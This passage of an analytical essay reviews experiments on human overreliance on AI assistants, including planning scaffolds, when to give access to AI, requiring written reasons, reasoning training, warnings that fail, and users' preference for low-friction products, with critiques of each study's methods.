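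The memory result is weaker than it looks. Only 159 people returned for the follow-up, which asked only what each brief had been about. The researchers accepted either topic as an answer for either brief, so someone who remembered only the first could get credit for both. People with the scaffold had also spent 70% longer on the first brief, and the extra time alone may have made it more memorable.

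Everyone had AI for both briefs, so the study shows that planning improves AI-assisted work and that some of the benefit carries over to the next task. It didn't test whether participants could write a better brief without AI, catch a planted error or resist a slant.

### Starting without AI

Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment on when during a task people should have access to AI, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). Its 393 participants each played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had polluted. They had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Some had a chatbot for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments,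 references to the documents and judgements of their reliability, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

| | AI at the start | AI throughout | AI at the end | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Documents recalled, 30 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

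With 10 minutes, people did better with AI from the start than with AI at the end, when many had no time left to use it. With 30 minutes, people who got AI at the end did better. This reversal was statistically significant, but no two groups' 30-minute essay scores differed significantly, so the paper's statement that early access "impaired" performance is too strong. The evidence on memory is a little better, since people who had AI throughout recalled significantly fewer documents straight afterwards than people who never had it. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between groups, which is another reason to distrust surveys that rely on such ratings.

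One-sidedness is the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. People without AI averaged about 5.1 arguments, nearly all on one side. Those who got AI at the end made as many but were significantly less one-sided. Eight of the 48 people in that group first argued only against the offer, then added an average of two arguments for it that the chatbot had also given. One participant had asked only whether the city should accept or reject the offer, and the chatbot replied with points on both sides.

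Of these experiments, this one came closest to testing whether opposing arguments help. It suggests that people could write their own case first and then ask for the other side. But the chatbot worked from a balanced set of documents, and a chatbot with a hidden slant might have made the essays more lopsided.

Other studies have tested people afterwards without AI. According to Kewenig and colleagues, Wong and Qiu (2026) found that students required to come up with ideas before consulting a chatbot did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without it. Zhi and colleagues similarly report that a model's explanations in mathematics helped most when students had already attempted the problem. But people can also learn without working alone first. In another experiment Kewenig and colleagues describe, people who practised cover letters with an AI that showed them good examples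 put in less effort, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received feedback from human editors.

In a simpler version of this remedy, users give their own answer before they see the AI's. This may protect a single decision without preventing people from learning a bias. In Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment, participants always answered before they saw the network's answer, and their first answers still drifted towards its bias. Practising alone first didn't protect the people who sorted tissue samples in Vicente and Matute's experiment either.

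### Making people check

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that make users weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a remedy of the first kind in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of them sound and four with planted flaws, such as a misapplied or invented theory with fictitious references. Students decided on each suggestion separately, and some had to write down their reasons.

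| Share of suggestions accepted | Sound | Flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reasons required | 81% | 65% |
| Written reasons required | 86% | 41% |

Requiring students to write reasons made them more selective without making them distrust everything. A remedy can reduce overreliance and still do harm. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and its user 60%, each answer the user rejects at random and replaces with their own is 20 percentage points less likely to be right. Students who wrote reasons still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial. The comparison covered 129 students in one activity, and the researchers didn't test whether students were any better at spotting flaws after the requirement was removed.

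Making people answer questions before they judge an AI's work doesn't always reduce overreliance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained an error. Before judging a draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to answer "what if" questions about changing a step, some did both and the rest did neither. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the assumptions group differed significantly only from the "what if" group, not from the group with no questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no questions.

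When a question is asked may matter more than how it is worded. The students in Tao and colleagues' study had to defend each decision as they made it, while the participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study answered questions about the plan and then reviewed the draft separately. None of these experiments compared the two arrangements, so this is only a guess.

The second kind of remedy has also had mixed results. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure". Explanations tended to make people rely on the AI more, whereas links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. Both explanations and links made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Expressions of uncertainty help people choose between answers only if they appear more often with wrong answers. *Framing an AI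 with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers have tested most of these remedies on decisions with a right and a wrong choice, and rarely on writing. It is therefore unclear how well they would work for Ruth.

### Training people to think, with and without ChatGPT

Schools could instead teach thinking directly. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, tested this on 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. OpenAI helped run the experiment, and four of the paper's twelve authors worked for the company during the project, one of them as a paid contractor.

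The researchers gave some classes training in causal reasoning, some access to ChatGPT, some both and some neither. The training was a short game with feedback, in which students practised explaining why one thing leads to another and saying what would prove them wrong. All the students then had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words on how the university shop could attract more alumni. Master's students graded the answers from 1 to 5.

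ChatGPT raised the grade by 0.86 points, from 2.09 for students with neither ChatGPT nor training, and made the answers more coherent. Training didn't raise the grade, but trained students explained more often why an idea should work (by about half a standard deviation) and when it might fail (by 0.85 standard deviations). Their ideas were also more varied. Students with both ChatGPT and training got the benefits of each, so having ChatGPT didn't stop them from using what they had learned.

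The missing effect on grades may partly reflect how the answers were graded. The rubric rewarded answers for meeting two standard marketing goals, and graders marked down unusual solutions. Bocconi University itself describes the task as particularly well suited to a language model.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) presents the result as evidence that AI can complement thinking skills, and says students "weren't simply handing over their assignments". The paper offers this only as an interpretation, because the experiment didn't trace how students reached their answers. The researchers also didn't retest the students who had used ChatGPT without it, so the experiment can't show whether using it strengthened or weakened their own reasoning. They asked the trained students to apply what the game had taught them straight after playing it, so we don't know how long the effect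 lasts. And because the researchers assigned students by class, and there were only 13 classes, differences between classes could have affected the results.

Training people about AI itself has less support. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six invented cases. Those whose chatbot gave advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose chatbot gave sound advice. The training didn't fully protect them from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped.

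Written advice to students did no better. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto without AI, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and brief guidance on using it to learn. On an exam taken without AI, neither ChatGPT group differed significantly from the group that studied without it, and the students with guidance had the lowest average. Building the guidance into the tool seems to work better, as it did for the Turkish pupils whose tutor withheld solutions. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports gains from teacher-designed AI support in a trial with 7,200 students. But the instructors chose their own measures of learning, and may not have tested students without AI.

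None of these trials taught people about social bias in AI and then measured whether they took on less of it. Some remedies are untested. In *PAUSE*, Alam (2026) offers an online self-check of people's AI habits and states that there is no evidence that its scores are reliable or valid.

### Why warnings fail

A warning is easy to add, but it seems to do very little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an argument for the other, labelled as coming from ChatGPT. They changed their minds in 15.9% of cases if they saw a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and in 15.3% if they didn't. The students gave the advice little weight even without a warning, so there was little reliance to reduce. That explanation doesn't apply to the slanted autocomplete,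 which shifted people's opinions just as much when researchers had told them about the slant.

General warnings probably fall short because they don't tell people which answers are wrong. People would have to check every answer, and most checks would find nothing. Practice with feedback does show people which answers were wrong, at least afterwards. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students learned to discount a bad adviser only when they saw the right answers. Requiring people to give reasons works differently, by making them put effort into each decision rather than relying on them to remember to do so.

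For bias, even a specific warning may not be enough, since Ruth can't tell what the letter about Anna leaves out just by rereading it. She would have a better chance of noticing that the draft omits the autumn delivery if the assistant first asked her to list the most important things Anna did that season. A product could also show her how often her last fifty letters mention leadership for men and for women. Both ideas follow from the evidence on planning and feedback, but these experiments tested neither.

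### Users may choose the easier product

A weakness of all these designs is that people may not want them. Participants with the planning scaffold wrote better briefs but rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. When participants were free to work as they liked on the second brief, 40% of all participants pasted large parts of the task's wording as their instructions, even though the best briefs could win a bonus. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, too, users found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that answered them missed the most errors.

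People seem to value the saving in effort even when they save no time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, gave 836 people short tasks such as summarising an article or naming Olympic medallists. Those with AI took about as long overall as those without it, but found the work less demanding. Of 401 other people asked to estimate how long the tasks would take, those asked about working with AI expected it to save them more than a minute per task. A company that adds friction could therefore lose customers to competitors that don't, even if its product leaves them better off. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may already be dropping a milder safeguard, the medical disclaimer, to win trust as they compete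 for users.

This objection is strongest for products that people choose for themselves. A university can require students to justify their use of AI, and Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who ask for 50 to 75 words on each decision to accept or reject an AI's output. An employer can require interviewers to assess candidates before seeing a ranking. Even then, the benefit has to justify the effort. Twelve extra minutes may be reasonable for a proposal that affects a whole city, but Ruth would probably, and perhaps rightly, refuse to spend them on every reference.

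Users' preferences are also an obstacle to making output less biased. Users may rate a stereotypical picture of an engineer above one that reverses the stereotype, just as people rated an agreeable chatbot above a critical one. Training a model on those ratings could strengthen the stereotype.

Users' preferences should not settle the matter, because other people bear some of the consequences. Ruth chooses the assistant, but Anna might miss a promotion, and she has no say in the ratings. For decisions about jobs, the law on equal treatment should take priority over what the user or the developer prefers. The case for leaving the choice to the user is stronger for a picture in a careers book, because the user knows what it is for. Developers still have to choose a default, and Google's pictures of Black and Asian German soldiers show how badly a default can fit a request. At a minimum, developers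 could publish their default and let users change it where nobody else's rights are at stake. When the purpose is unclear, the product could ask whether the user wants today's workforce or an equal mix, though that would add more friction.
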